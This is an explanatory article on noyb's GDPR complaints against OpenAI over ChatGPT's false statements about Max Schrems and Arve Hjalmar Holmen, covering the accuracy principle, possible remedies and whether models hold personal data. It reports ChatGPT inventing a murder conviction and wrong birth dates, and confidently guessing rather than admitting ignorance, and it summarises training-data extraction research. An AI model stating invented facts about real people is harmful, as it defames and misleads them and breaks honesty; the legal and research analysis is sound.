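# noyb and the debate on enforcing GDPR rights against large language models

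## The two complaints against OpenAI and the rights they rely on

noyb is a non-profit organisation in Vienna that brings cases under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which has been in force since May 2018 and also applies in Norway. In April 2024 and March 2025 noyb filed complaints against OpenAI, the American company that runs the chatbot ChatGPT, because ChatGPT had produced false statements about real people. One was a wrong date of birth, the other an invented murder conviction. noyb argues that such statements breach the GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate, and that a company unable to correct them is processing the data unlawfully. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the first complaint as pending in autumn 2026, and noyb listed the second the same way.

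The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded noyb (short for "none of your business") and still manages it without pay. He is known for two lawsuits that led the EU's Court of Justice to strike down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. Article 80 of the GDPR lets non-profit bodies represent individuals, so noyb acts in the name of a person whose data are at stake. It usually goes to a data protection authority, the independent national or regional regulator that handles GDPR complaints. noyb's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the fines resulting from the organisation's work at €2 billion, many of them uncollected while companies appeal. noyb chooses cases for their effect beyond the individual. Its *How we work* separates "standard setting cases", which seek a ruling from the highest European bodies on unsettled law, from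 "enforcement actions", in which noyb considers the law clear and wants an authority to apply it. Its annual reports list both OpenAI complaints as enforcement actions. That category is loose, since it also includes preparations for a class action, but it fits the way noyb's lawyers present the breach as obvious. A decision on either complaint would still set a precedent.

### The provisions

Article 4(1) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", called the data subject. The definition does not require the information to be true, and Article 16 gives people a right to have "inaccurate personal data" corrected, which would make little sense if the law did not cover false information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly treats an invented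 biography or allegation about a named person as personal data processed by the model's operator. "Processing" covers almost any use of data, including storing and sending it. The controller decides why and how the data is processed and is responsible for compliance. The second complaint names OpenAI OpCo, LLC, in San Francisco, as does noyb's entry for the first.

The accuracy principle, in Article 5(1)(d), requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". The controller must also take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify, without delay, data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". Because of those two qualifications, a chatbot company can argue that no reasonable step would remove a given error, or that the purpose of a text generator is not to state facts. Article 5(2) puts the burden on the controller, which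 must be able to demonstrate that it complies.

A data subject can act on this through several rights. Under Article 15, the right of access, people can ask whether a controller processes data about them, obtain a copy, and learn the purposes and recipients. If the data did not come from them, the controller must also supply any available information about its source. Article 16 is the right to rectification. Article 17, the right to erasure, applies on listed grounds, including unlawful processing, with exceptions for purposes such as freedom of expression and information. The controller ordinarily has one month to answer a request and can take two more if the request is complex.

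If the answer is unsatisfactory, the data subject can complain to an authority. Under Article 58, the authority can investigate, order the controller to comply with the request, and order it to bring its processing into line with the GDPR, if need be in a specified manner. It can also temporarily or permanently limit or ban the processing. It can impose a fine, which for a breach of the accuracy principle can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

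### How ChatGPT produces a statement about a person

ChatGPT's text comes from a large language model, a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's parameters, which are numbers set by training on a vast body of text.

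Suppose a model is completing the text "Max Schrems was born on". In the training text a date nearly always follows such words, so the model gives most of the probability to dates, perhaps 5% to one day and 4% to another. If the true date was rare or missing in the training text, little makes it more probable than other dates. The model still produces a fluent sentence with a date in it, and because the software usually draws at random among the likelier tokens, the same question can produce a different date the next time. No step in this procedure looks the person up in a record. A model can still get many facts right, since it can reproduce those that its training text repeated often, a capacity known as memorisation. But the same calculation produces both true and false statements, and they look alike to the reader. Researchers call the false ones hallucinations, and *Beyond Accuracy*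 (2025) attributes them partly to "optimisation towards plausible token sequences rather than epistemic validity".

Besides the model, ChatGPT includes an interface, web search, a memory function that can carry details over from earlier chats, and output filters that block or change a response before the user sees it. All of these can alter what ChatGPT displays about a person without changing the model's parameters. When web search finds a page about someone, the page's text is added to the model's input, which makes a true answer more likely. When a filter detects a name, the user gets a refusal. This matters legally because OpenAI can stop displaying a false statement without correcting the model that generated it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes whether a filter can satisfy the accuracy duty, in place of a change to the model, as "the open doctrinal question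 of this decade". That description is hard to reconcile with noyb's view that it is merely enforcing clear law.

### Schrems's date of birth

The complainant in 2024 was Schrems himself. noyb referred only to a "public figure", but Meyer's *Fortune* article *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI's ‘hallucinations’* (2024) reported that Schrems had confirmed it. His date of birth was not available online, and ChatGPT gave various wrong dates when asked for it. On 4 December 2023 Schrems asked OpenAI for access to his data and erasure of the false date. The company replied on 7 February 2024 that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), despite the access request OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data it processed, their sources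 or their recipients.

noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on 29 April 2024, under its own case number C078. It alleges breaches of the accuracy principle and of the right of access. It asks the authority to investigate OpenAI's processing and the measures the company takes to keep personal data accurate in its language models. It also wants an order that OpenAI comply with the access request and bring its processing into line with the GDPR, and a fine to secure compliance in future. In June 2024 OpenAI sent Schrems a further reply on access. The case log, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that this one, too, seemed incomplete.

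Before Schrems, the Polish security researcher Lukasz Olejnik had complained about OpenAI to Poland's data protection authority in 2023, as Meyer notes. Little was at stake in a birthday, and the German technology news site heise online later called the case "relatively small" in *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. But the example was well chosen. A date of birth is either right or wrong, so nobody can defend the answer as opinion or summary. The true date was also not online, so a correct answer would have been close to a lucky guess. noyb objects that ChatGPT kept supplying dates when it should have told users that it lacked the information.

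The missing date also makes the access request harder to fulfil. If a model generates a date as it answers, that date may not come from any document, and OpenAI would then have no source to name. noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf said that a company can at least keep records of its training data and so have some idea where its information comes from. That is a reasonable demand, but such records could only show which texts about Schrems were used in training, not why the model produced one wrong date rather than another.

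### The invented murders

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed for him, the answer described a father whose sons, aged 7 and 10, were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It also stated that Holmen had been convicted of murdering them and of attempting to murder his third son, and was serving 21 years in prison.

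None of this had happened, but Trondheim is Holmen's home town, and he does have three sons. The complaint also describes the age gap between his sons as "eerily similar" to the one in the story. heise online reported that the ages themselves were correct, which noyb does not claim. The true details make the story worse because they tie it to one identifiable man and make it more believable to anyone who knows him. Holmen says in noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) that he fears people think "there is no smoke without fire". noyb does not allege that anyone else had read the answer, but the complaint describes the harm that would follow if it leaked or reappeared in Holmen's community. A statement can breach the GDPR even if nobody reads it, because generating and storing it already count as processing.

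The source of the true details is uncertain. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that Holmen had asked about his brother and other things earlier in the same chat, and that noyb released a screenshot of the accusation without the full conversation. noyb told the outlet that ChatGPT's memory function was off, which rules out details from previous chats but not from earlier messages in the same one. If Holmen had mentioned Trondheim or his sons there, the model could have repeated those details without having learned anything about him in training. noyb also said the answer could be recreated from other accounts, but published no evidence. The Decoder failed to reproduce it with ChatGPT and four other chatbots, but that shows little, since OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT in the meantime. The murder story is false regardless, but these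 gaps in the evidence leave open whether the model held any data about Holmen at all.

Holmen contacted OpenAI and received what noyb calls a "template-answer". On 20 March 2025 noyb took the case to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. (noyb's website files it as C097, although the document itself bears the number C096.) The complaint alleges one breach, of the accuracy principle, and makes four requests:

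- OpenAI should delete the defamatory output.
- It should "fine-tune" the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. Fine-tuning is a further round of training on selected examples, which changes the parameters.
- While the authority investigates, it should temporarily limit OpenAI's processing of Holmen's data.
- The authority should fine OpenAI.

The first request, deletion, applied to the original conversation, which still existed under a permanent link when noyb filed. The second, fine-tuning, applied to the model. ChatGPT now had web search and had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but noyb still asked for fine-tuning because the false data might remain inside the system. Unlike the Austrian complaint, which asked in general terms for lawful processing, the Norwegian one names a technical remedy, so OpenAI could reply that the remedy does not work.

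The legal argument takes up three short paragraphs. noyb quotes the duty to take every reasonable step but omits the words about the purposes of the processing, and it does not identify a step that OpenAI should have taken before Holmen typed his question. An authority would have to supply both. noyb's public statement also accuses OpenAI of ignoring the right of access, but the complaint does not include that claim.

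That choice separates the two cases more than the gravity of the falsehoods does. The accuracy principle has no threshold of seriousness, so on noyb's reading a wrong birthday breaches it just as an invented murder does. Seriousness counts when an authority sets a fine, and it may also affect how much effort is "reasonable". Holmen's case is much stronger in this respect, and he is a more sympathetic complainant than Schrems, who chairs a campaigning organisation and had asked a chatbot for his own birthday. Critics already accuse noyb of manufacturing disputes. *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, objects that noyb recruited people to front thousands of automatically generated complaints about cookie banners. Holmen had a grievance of his own. But the authority handling Schrems's complaint could find that OpenAI answered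 the access request inadequately, order a better answer, and say very little about hallucinations. The authority handling Holmen's complaint cannot make a finding against OpenAI without deciding what accuracy requires of a language model.

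## Whether false statements breach the accuracy duty, and whether technical difficulty excuses them

noyb's argument against OpenAI has five steps:

1. What ChatGPT states about an identifiable person is personal data.
2. The statement is false.
3. OpenAI is the controller.
4. OpenAI has not taken every reasonable step to erase or rectify the statement.
5. If OpenAI is unable to do so, its processing is unlawful. The inability does not make the GDPR inapplicable.

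In the last step of its argument, in paragraph 30 of the 2024 complaint, noyb treats OpenAI's main defence as an admission. OpenAI's insistence that it cannot correct a false statement strengthens noyb's case that the company should not be generating such statements at all.

According to the same complaint, OpenAI also objected on legal grounds to the only remedy it said it had, which was to block everything about Schrems. OpenAI argued that because he is a public figure, such a block would violate the company's freedom to inform and "the general public's right to be informed".

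OpenAI has made a weaker claim to users in general than it made to Schrems, implying that some corrections are possible. *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (Christakis, 2024) quotes the company's privacy policy as it stood in December 2024. In it, OpenAI told users not to rely on the factual accuracy of its models' output and invited people to report errors about themselves. It warned that it "may not be able to correct the inaccuracy in every instance", and offered in that case to remove the person's data from ChatGPT's output.

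Lukasz Olejnik, the Polish researcher who complained before Schrems, had already tested both offers. In March 2023 he asked OpenAI to give him his data and to correct a biography in which ChatGPT gave the wrong title and date for one of his papers. His lawyer recounts the replies in Gawronski (2023), *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*. OpenAI first treated the matter as settled because it had blocked ChatGPT from answering questions that contained Olejnik's name. In April it wrote that it was "unable to change the information" but could stop ChatGPT from generating his name. In August 2023 Olejnik asked the Polish data protection authority to order the correction and a proper answer to his access request.

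Reuters' *Poland investigates OpenAI over privacy concerns* reported that the authority had confirmed it was investigating. In May 2025 its president said that a decision was weeks away (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). But in July 2026 Skowron wrote in *RODO zabija rozwój AI?* that the authority had been failing to cope with algorithms' errors for three years. This suggests that no decision had followed, although it is a journalist's remark about the authority in general.

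### Whether an invented statement is personal data

The GDPR's definition of personal data covers false information, so noyb's first step seems sound. But in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026) consider whether a hallucination is personal data a harder question than whether it is accurate. They point out that a hallucination is new content, not a copy of an error in the training data. In their view, whether it is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional.

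Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a crime story with Arve Hjalmar Holmen as the villain. The story might contain the same murders as the answer Holmen received, but a reader who knew about the request would not take it for a factual report. Under the appearance test, the GDPR would not apply to the story. But Article 4(1) covers "any information" relating to a person and makes no exception for fiction. It seems simpler to treat the story as personal data that is not inaccurate, because it does not purport to state facts. The choice affects other rights too, because if the story is not personal data, Holmen cannot ask for access to it or for its erasure.

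Neither approach helps OpenAI against noyb. Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered as though reporting facts about his life. A bare date of birth given in reply to a question about a real person also reads as fact.

OpenAI is also fairly clearly the controller in these two cases, since it runs both the model and the chatbot. Christakis leaves aside the harder situation in which another company builds a product on OpenAI's model and the two have to divide responsibility.

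### Whether a chatbot has to be accurate

The GDPR requires accuracy "having regard to the purposes" of the processing, and a text generator has many uses. The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), built its provisional guidance of April 2024 on this point. Its *Generative AI third call for evidence* states that a model that sorts customer queries needs to be more accurate than one that suggests storylines for video games. Christakis agrees, and adds translation, brainstorming and grammar correction to the uses that carry little risk. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, funded his study. The ICO applies the United Kingdom's own version of the GDPR, so its view does not bind any authority in the EU or Norway.

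The principle is sensible, but it does not settle who defines the purpose of a general chatbot. If OpenAI could define ChatGPT's purpose as producing plausible text, no false statement would breach the accuracy principle. The ICO avoids this result by considering a model's use as well as its design. It warns of the harm that can follow when users wrongly rely on a model for facts.

The ChatGPT taskforce of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's data protection authorities agree on common positions, took a similar line in May 2024. It accepted that the purpose of the processing was to train ChatGPT and not necessarily to provide accurate information. It also observed, as Reuters reported, that the training approach can lead to "biased or made up outputs" and that users are likely to take ChatGPT's output as accurate. It still held that OpenAI must comply with the accuracy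 principle.

That seems right for both of noyb's cases. When someone asks for a date of birth, the only useful answer is the true date or a statement that the system does not have it. OpenAI has also added web search to ChatGPT, which makes it harder to argue that people should not use it to look things up.

OpenAI's other answer, given to Olejnik, is that the ChatGPT interface and the terms of use both warn users about false output. Christakis prefers to call such notices "explainers", because they teach users how the system works. The taskforce also wanted explicit warnings, but found that they were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. A general warning applies equally to true and false sentences, so it does not help readers, such as Holmen's neighbours, tell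 them apart. The warning is also addressed to the user rather than to the person the statement is about, who holds the GDPR right.

### Whether technical difficulty is an excuse

Christakis suggests that the words "every reasonable step" may leave OpenAI some room, because they may not cover measures that are excessively costly or technically unfeasible. Article 25(1), on data protection by design, likewise lets a controller take account of the state of the art and the cost of implementation. In its *Google v Spain* judgment on search engines, the EU's Court of Justice asked the operator to act within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities".

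The taskforce took a stricter view, writing that controllers cannot invoke technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR, particularly since Article 25 obliges them to consider data protection when they design a system. The two positions are closer than they look. If one remedy is impossible, OpenAI need not perform it, but it still has to take the other steps open to it. It can always stop ChatGPT from answering, so compliance is never strictly impossible. The dispute is therefore about how much of a burden is acceptable, including the burden on users who lose true information along with the false.

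On this reading, the fifth step of noyb's argument is sound but proves less than noyb wants. If accuracy meant the complete absence of error, no company could lawfully let a language model write about living people. Christakis warns against that outcome, and against fines for harmless mistakes such as getting a celebrity's birthday wrong. The accuracy duty avoids this by requiring only "reasonable" measures. But noyb then has to identify a measure that OpenAI could reasonably have taken, which brings the argument back to its fourth step.

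The qualification is limited in a way that favours the complainants, because it belongs to the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), under which a controller may either erase or rectify inaccurate data. Article 16 has no such wording and entitles a person to rectification without undue delay. Articles 16 and 17 are separate rights, and the data subject chooses which to use. The taskforce noted that OpenAI suggests moving "from rectification to erasure" when it finds rectification unfeasible, as quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. Erasure may satisfy the accuracy principle, but it does not answer an Article 16 request. Olejnik asked for rectification and could supply the right title and date, so on this point his complaint is harder for OpenAI to answer than Schrems's request for erasure.

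William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* describes the taskforce's conclusions as "preliminary views", and Reuters reported that they represented a "common denominator" among authorities whose investigations were still running. They are not a ruling, so an authority could depart from them after examining what OpenAI can actually do.

The freedom-of-expression defence also depends on what OpenAI can do. Article 17 makes an exception for freedom of expression and information, and the public has an interest in reading about Schrems but no comparable interest in a wrong birthday. Christakis accepts that a provider may sometimes refuse to remove information about a public figure, but holds that it should still make every reasonable effort to remove inaccuracies. OpenAI's defence is therefore a good objection to blocking everything about Schrems, but not to blocking only the date. Holmen had no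 public role, so in his case the defence would carry little weight even against a complete block.

### Why the model guesses

Whether a narrower remedy exists depends partly on why the model produces a date at all. Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues (2025), three of whom worked at OpenAI, studied almost the same case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

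Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A birthday is an arbitrary fact: nothing else about a person allows the model to work it out. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. In their simplified setting, with 364 wrong dates for every right one, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

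Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose fact appears only once. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the probabilities the model assigns and the frequencies in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, and the term with N shrinks as the training text grows, so the error rate is at least roughly s. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because s is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. Schrems's birthday was not online, so the text probably leaves it out.

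The bound applies to base models, which have only been through pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that every language model must hallucinate. Their counterexample is a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would be a poor chatbot, but it shows that a system can avoid false statements by declining to answer.

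### What OpenAI could do about the date

The remedy OpenAI described to Schrems, a filter on his name, would leave the model's parameters unchanged. It would also block everything true about him and affect other people with the same name. For a private person, that loss may be acceptable. Christakis describes classifiers that estimate whether a name belongs to a public figure and block the answer if it does not. These would protect Holmen but not Schrems. A name filter could satisfy an Article 17 request as far as ChatGPT's output is concerned, but not an Article 16 request, because it supplies no correct information.

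A narrower filter would check whether an answer concerns Schrems and states his date of birth, and would remove only the date. In December 2024 Christakis wrote that filters "might become able" to do this, but he also reported that existing systems could recognise names and personal attributes in an answer and check for an approved removal request before responding. A company that has these parts could presumably combine them. Christakis's account relies heavily on what developers say about their own products and gives no figures for how often the filters fail. The narrower filter would certainly fail sometimes, for example when a user asked for Schrems's age or put the question in another language. But a step can be reasonable without being perfect, and this filter would give Schrems most of the erasure he asked for while leaving the rest of his biography available.

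The same software could replace the false date with the correct one, which would come close to rectification under Article 16. This would be straightforward for Olejnik's paper, but Schrems would first have to give OpenAI a date that was not online, and ChatGPT would then show it to anyone who asked. Erasure is the better remedy for him, although even a filter requires OpenAI to keep a record of his name and his request.

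The fine-tuning that noyb requested for Holmen would train the model on examples of the right answer or of a refusal. Model editing is more direct, because engineers look for the parameters that contribute most to a particular answer and alter them. Unlike filters, both methods also affect products that use the model without ChatGPT's other software. Neither guarantees the same result for every wording of the question, and a change made for one person can affect answers about others. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new facts first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. If the new answer held up across different wordings, changing the model would be the fullest form of rectification, but OpenAI would have to repeat the work and the checks for each complainant and each new model.

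Unlearning is further training intended to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the model from scratch. It suits true facts that the model has memorised, but not the false birthday it gives for Schrems, because there may be no text containing that date to unlearn. Removing other texts about him would only worsen the lack of information that leads the model to produce a false date. An Article 17 request aimed at a hallucination may need a quite different remedy from one aimed at a memorised address. Whether the model holds the false date in any legal sense is a separate question.

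Web search worked reasonably well for Holmen, since ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer once it could look him up. But search does not change the model's parameters, and it depends on what it finds. In Schrems's case there was no page with the correct date, and a page with a wrong one would make matters worse. Kalai and colleagues warn that a model trained to guess will still guess when its search finds nothing reliable. Search therefore improves accuracy in general but does not ensure that any one person's data are correct, which is what Articles 16 and 17 require.

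The remaining option is to train the model to say that it does not know. According to Kalai and colleagues, the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A blind guess at a birthday scores 1/365 on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so a developer who trains for high scores trains the model to guess. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also describes how human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and how this preference carries over into training.

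Kalai and colleagues propose penalising mistakes and stating the penalty in the question. A test might instruct the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, with one point for a correct answer, minus nine for a wrong one and zero for "I don't know". In general, the penalty for a confidence threshold t is t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. Under the 90% rule, the blind guess at a birthday would score about minus nine on average, so abstaining is better. Kalai and colleagues analyse incentives but do not test a retrained chatbot, so they do not show how far the change would reduce false statements about people.

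Abstention still fits Schrems's case better than any other change to the model. It removes the false date without requiring the true one, and it protects people who have never complained. It also matches noyb's objection that ChatGPT should have told users it lacked the information. A model that usually abstains may still guess occasionally, so OpenAI would also need the narrow filter to satisfy an individual request. Abstention would not satisfy Olejnik's request under Article 16, which was for the correct title.

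The claim "cannot correct" is still defensible if it means that OpenAI has no reliable way to change a single fact inside a model without risking other errors. But it is a weak reason for continuing to show people a wrong birthday. Under Article 5(2), OpenAI would bear the burden of explaining to an authority why it could not filter the date alone.

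## Whether a language model contains personal data

Whether Schrems or Holmen can demand more than a filter on ChatGPT's output depends partly on whether the model itself holds personal data about them. On 15 July 2024 the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg, known by its initials as HmbBfDI, answered that no language model holds personal data about anyone. HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper, sets out three theses:

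1. A language model stores no personal data, so merely keeping one on a computer is not processing under the GDPR. An AI system built on the model must still comply when it processes personal data, especially in its output.
2. People have no GDPR rights over the model itself. They can demand access, rectification or erasure for the system's inputs and outputs.
3. Training on personal data must comply with the GDPR, but a breach during training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

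Denmark's authority had taken a similar view of AI models in 2023, comparing them to statistical reports.

### Tokens and "Mia Müller"

HmbBfDI starts from the fact that software cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number before a model processes it. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", fragments that also occur in other words. The model does not store the full name. Training only sets parameters that make "ller" more likely to follow "Mü" than "he", which would produce *Mühe*, the German for "effort". HmbBfDI considers this a pattern of the German language that contains no information about a woman called Mia Müller.

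The description of tokens is correct, but it does little to show that a model contains no personal data. A paper file can contain personal data even though no single letter in it is about anyone. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, makes the same point with a scanned CV, which is stored as an image file containing only numbers and which a person needs software to read. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) confirms that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

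HmbBfDI's paper uses the sample sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). It explains how a model joins "gel" and "ogen" to form the verb, but not the harder question of what would make the model attach that verb to this name rather than another. VISCHER objects that HmbBfDI looks at individual tokens and their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them) and ignores the rest of the network. The later layers combine all the tokens in the prompt, so a whole name can affect what follows.

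HmbBfDI adds that training differs from encryption because no key restores the original texts in full. That is true, but the GDPR protects information about people, and a single fact about a person is enough to count as personal data. VISCHER gives the example of Donald Trump's birthday, which OpenAI's GPT-4o reliably produced when VISCHER queried the model without the ChatGPT application. Common models also name Trump when asked who was born on that date, so a user does not have to supply his name.

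### Whether the link to a person must be "targeted"

HmbBfDI's legal argument starts from things that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data. An IP address connects online activity to a user, a vehicle identification number leads indirectly to the car's owner, and exam answers serve to assess a candidate. HmbBfDI argues that these all have a "targeted association" with a person, which tokens and parameters lack. It therefore considers that the model does not contain personal data, however easily someone could extract a name and a fact from it.

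The Court's own test is broader. In its 2017 *Nowak* judgment, about a trainee accountant in Ireland who wanted to see his exam script, it held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. HmbBfDI's word "targeted" corresponds to purpose, but content alone is enough, and a birth date relates to someone by its content whether or not anybody designed the system to record it. The exam answers also fit poorly into a list of identifiers, because they are information about a candidate whom other details identify. In a language model, the name in the prompt can identify the person.

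*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Nolte, Finck and Meding of the University of Tübingen, responds similarly to the Danish comparison. It argues that nobody can query a statistical report with a person's name and get that person's details back.

### A birth date in numbers

Suppose that Anna Berger, an invented person, was born on 3 May and that the training text often mentions the date. After the words "Anna Berger was born on", the model gives 3 May a probability of 0.9. A random guess at the day and month would be right with probability 1/365, or about 0.0027, so the model's probability for the true date is about 330 times that of chance. Identifying one day of the year takes log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits of information, and the model's prediction provides log₂(0.9 × 365) ≈ 8.4 of them.

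The prompt contains her name but not the date, and the software that runs the model is the same for everybody. If the probability of 3 May falls back to about 1/365 when a tester substitutes other names, the link between Berger and her birthday must be in the parameters. The link may be spread over millions of them, but that only makes it hard to find. Its content is about Anna Berger, so it relates to her under the *Nowak* test.

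In another example, Jonas Weber's birthday never appeared in the training text. The model assigns a probability of 5% to 9 October, 4% to 14 October and the rest to other days. Asked once, it answers 9 October, which is wrong but is still personal data about Weber. The 5% is well above chance, but the model may favour the same dates for any similar name, in which case its parameters hold nothing about his birthday. VISCHER compares this to a program that pairs names with random dates and so can generate personal data without containing any.

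A false date can also be stable. Suppose the model gives 9 October a probability of 0.9 after Weber's name but not after other names, because the training text often mentions him alongside someone born on that day. No document gave this as Weber's birthday, yet the parameters link it to him as strongly as they link 3 May to Berger. VISCHER accepts that training can create such associations by accident, and the EDPB expressly includes inaccurate data that a model has "statistically inferred". Whether a hallucinated date counts as personal data in the model therefore depends on how strongly the model links it to the person.

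VISCHER tried this on Schrems. At three settings of the temperature, which controls how randomly the software chooses among likely tokens, GPT-4o gave three different days in the same month and year. A reworded question produced a fourth. But when VISCHER asked about "Maximilian" instead of "Max", the model gave that fourth day with a relatively high probability. VISCHER concluded that the model contained the month and year, but contained a day only under the longer name. The test used few answers and a later model than the one Schrems had complained about, so it does not show what OpenAI's system contained in 2023. An authority could repeat the test on a larger scale.

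### How much effort extraction takes

HmbBfDI also has a fallback argument, based on the Court's *Breyer* judgment of 2016. That case concerned the changing IP addresses that German government websites recorded. The Court held that a person is not identifiable if identification is illegal or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. HmbBfDI applies this to attacks that make models reproduce training data. These attacks require expertise, and access to the training data to check that the output is not a hallucination. Overcoming a developer's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany.

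The best-known experiment at the time was *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. They spent about 200 dollars on queries to the model then behind ChatGPT and compared its output with nine terabytes of web text. Counting only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some of which contained people's e-mail addresses and phone numbers. HmbBfDI rightly objects that the 200 dollars covered only the queries, not the researchers' expertise, time and work in comparing texts. But the researchers needed the comparison to prove where a passage came from, and someone who only wants Anna Berger's birthday doesn't need that proof.

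Later research has extended the finding to other models. In a blog post (*AI hot mess*), the German law professor Paulina Jo Pesch lists extractions in 2025 from GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude. Researchers have recovered software code, copyrighted texts and personal contact details from language models. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training text word for word, with a greater risk for larger models and frequently repeated passages. In January 2026, Bortnikov and Gosten, two staff members at Germany's federal data protection authority, also concluded in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* that personal data can be extracted from large language models, although the studies they cited dated from 2022 and 2023.

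These results show that extraction happens in practice, but not how much information about private individuals OpenAI's current models contain. Pesch warns that most findings about one model or version do not apply to others.

For a public chatbot, the effort needed to extract personal data should be measured by ordinary questions rather than attacks. Pesch notes in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, submitted to the federal authority in August 2025, that users can extract training data with a question as simple as "Who is...?". Asking it is legal and takes almost no effort. HmbBfDI's own advice is also hard to reconcile with its thesis. HmbBfDI tells organisations to protect their models against the extraction of personal data, but adds in a footnote that the extracted records may not be personal data.

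### A case-by-case answer

In a December 2024 opinion requested by the Irish authority, the EDPB said that a model designed to provide personal data from its training when someone asks about a particular person cannot be anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used, the likelihood that someone could extract that data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident, is insignificant.

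Authorities have to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from the model. They can expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can access. Output filters make it less likely that a query will produce personal data, but they do not protect against a person with direct access to the parameters. The developer has to document its claim that the model contains no personal data. If the authority considers the documents unconvincing, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

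This standard is hard to meet. Pesch concludes from similar reasoning that general-purpose models are personal data, because someone is likely to identify at least some of the people in them. D64 (2025), a German association for digital policy, considers it almost impossible for a model open to unlimited users to count as anonymous. Both are probably right about the models behind ChatGPT. But a model that fails the test because one person can be identified does not necessarily contain data about another, so an authority could find that OpenAI's model is not anonymous and still reject a complaint from someone about whom the model holds nothing.

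VISCHER takes a middle position, in which the same model can contain personal data for one user and none for another. It treats the prompt as a key to the data. On this view, a company that uses a model only to translate manuals has no reason to ask about Berger, so for that company the model contains no personal data about her. The Court of Justice has since given this approach some support. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), an EU agency had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, replaced their names with codes, and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that such comments can be personal data for the agency, which could decode them, but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying who wrote them.

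The comparison is imperfect because Deloitte had the comments but not the names, whereas a ChatGPT user has the name but not the information. The ruling fits the translation company better than it fits OpenAI, which offers its model to anyone with a question. VISCHER accepts that such a provider must expect questions about public figures like Schrems, but suggests that it need not expect questions about other people until someone asks them. But people commonly look up themselves, as Holmen did, as well as their neighbours and job applicants. For OpenAI, the middle view therefore leads to much the same result as the EDPB's.

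Copyright courts have faced a related question. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. It held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of nine songs' lyrics in their parameters, because simple prompts made the models output them. The same month the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image generator was not an infringing copy, because the finished model stored none of the photographs used to train it. The two courts considered different evidence and applied different laws, and neither was applying the GDPR. The Munich ruling weakens the argument that a model cannot store a text once training has turned it into probabilities. But copyright protects the wording of a text, and a model could hold Berger's birthday without reproducing any sentence about her.

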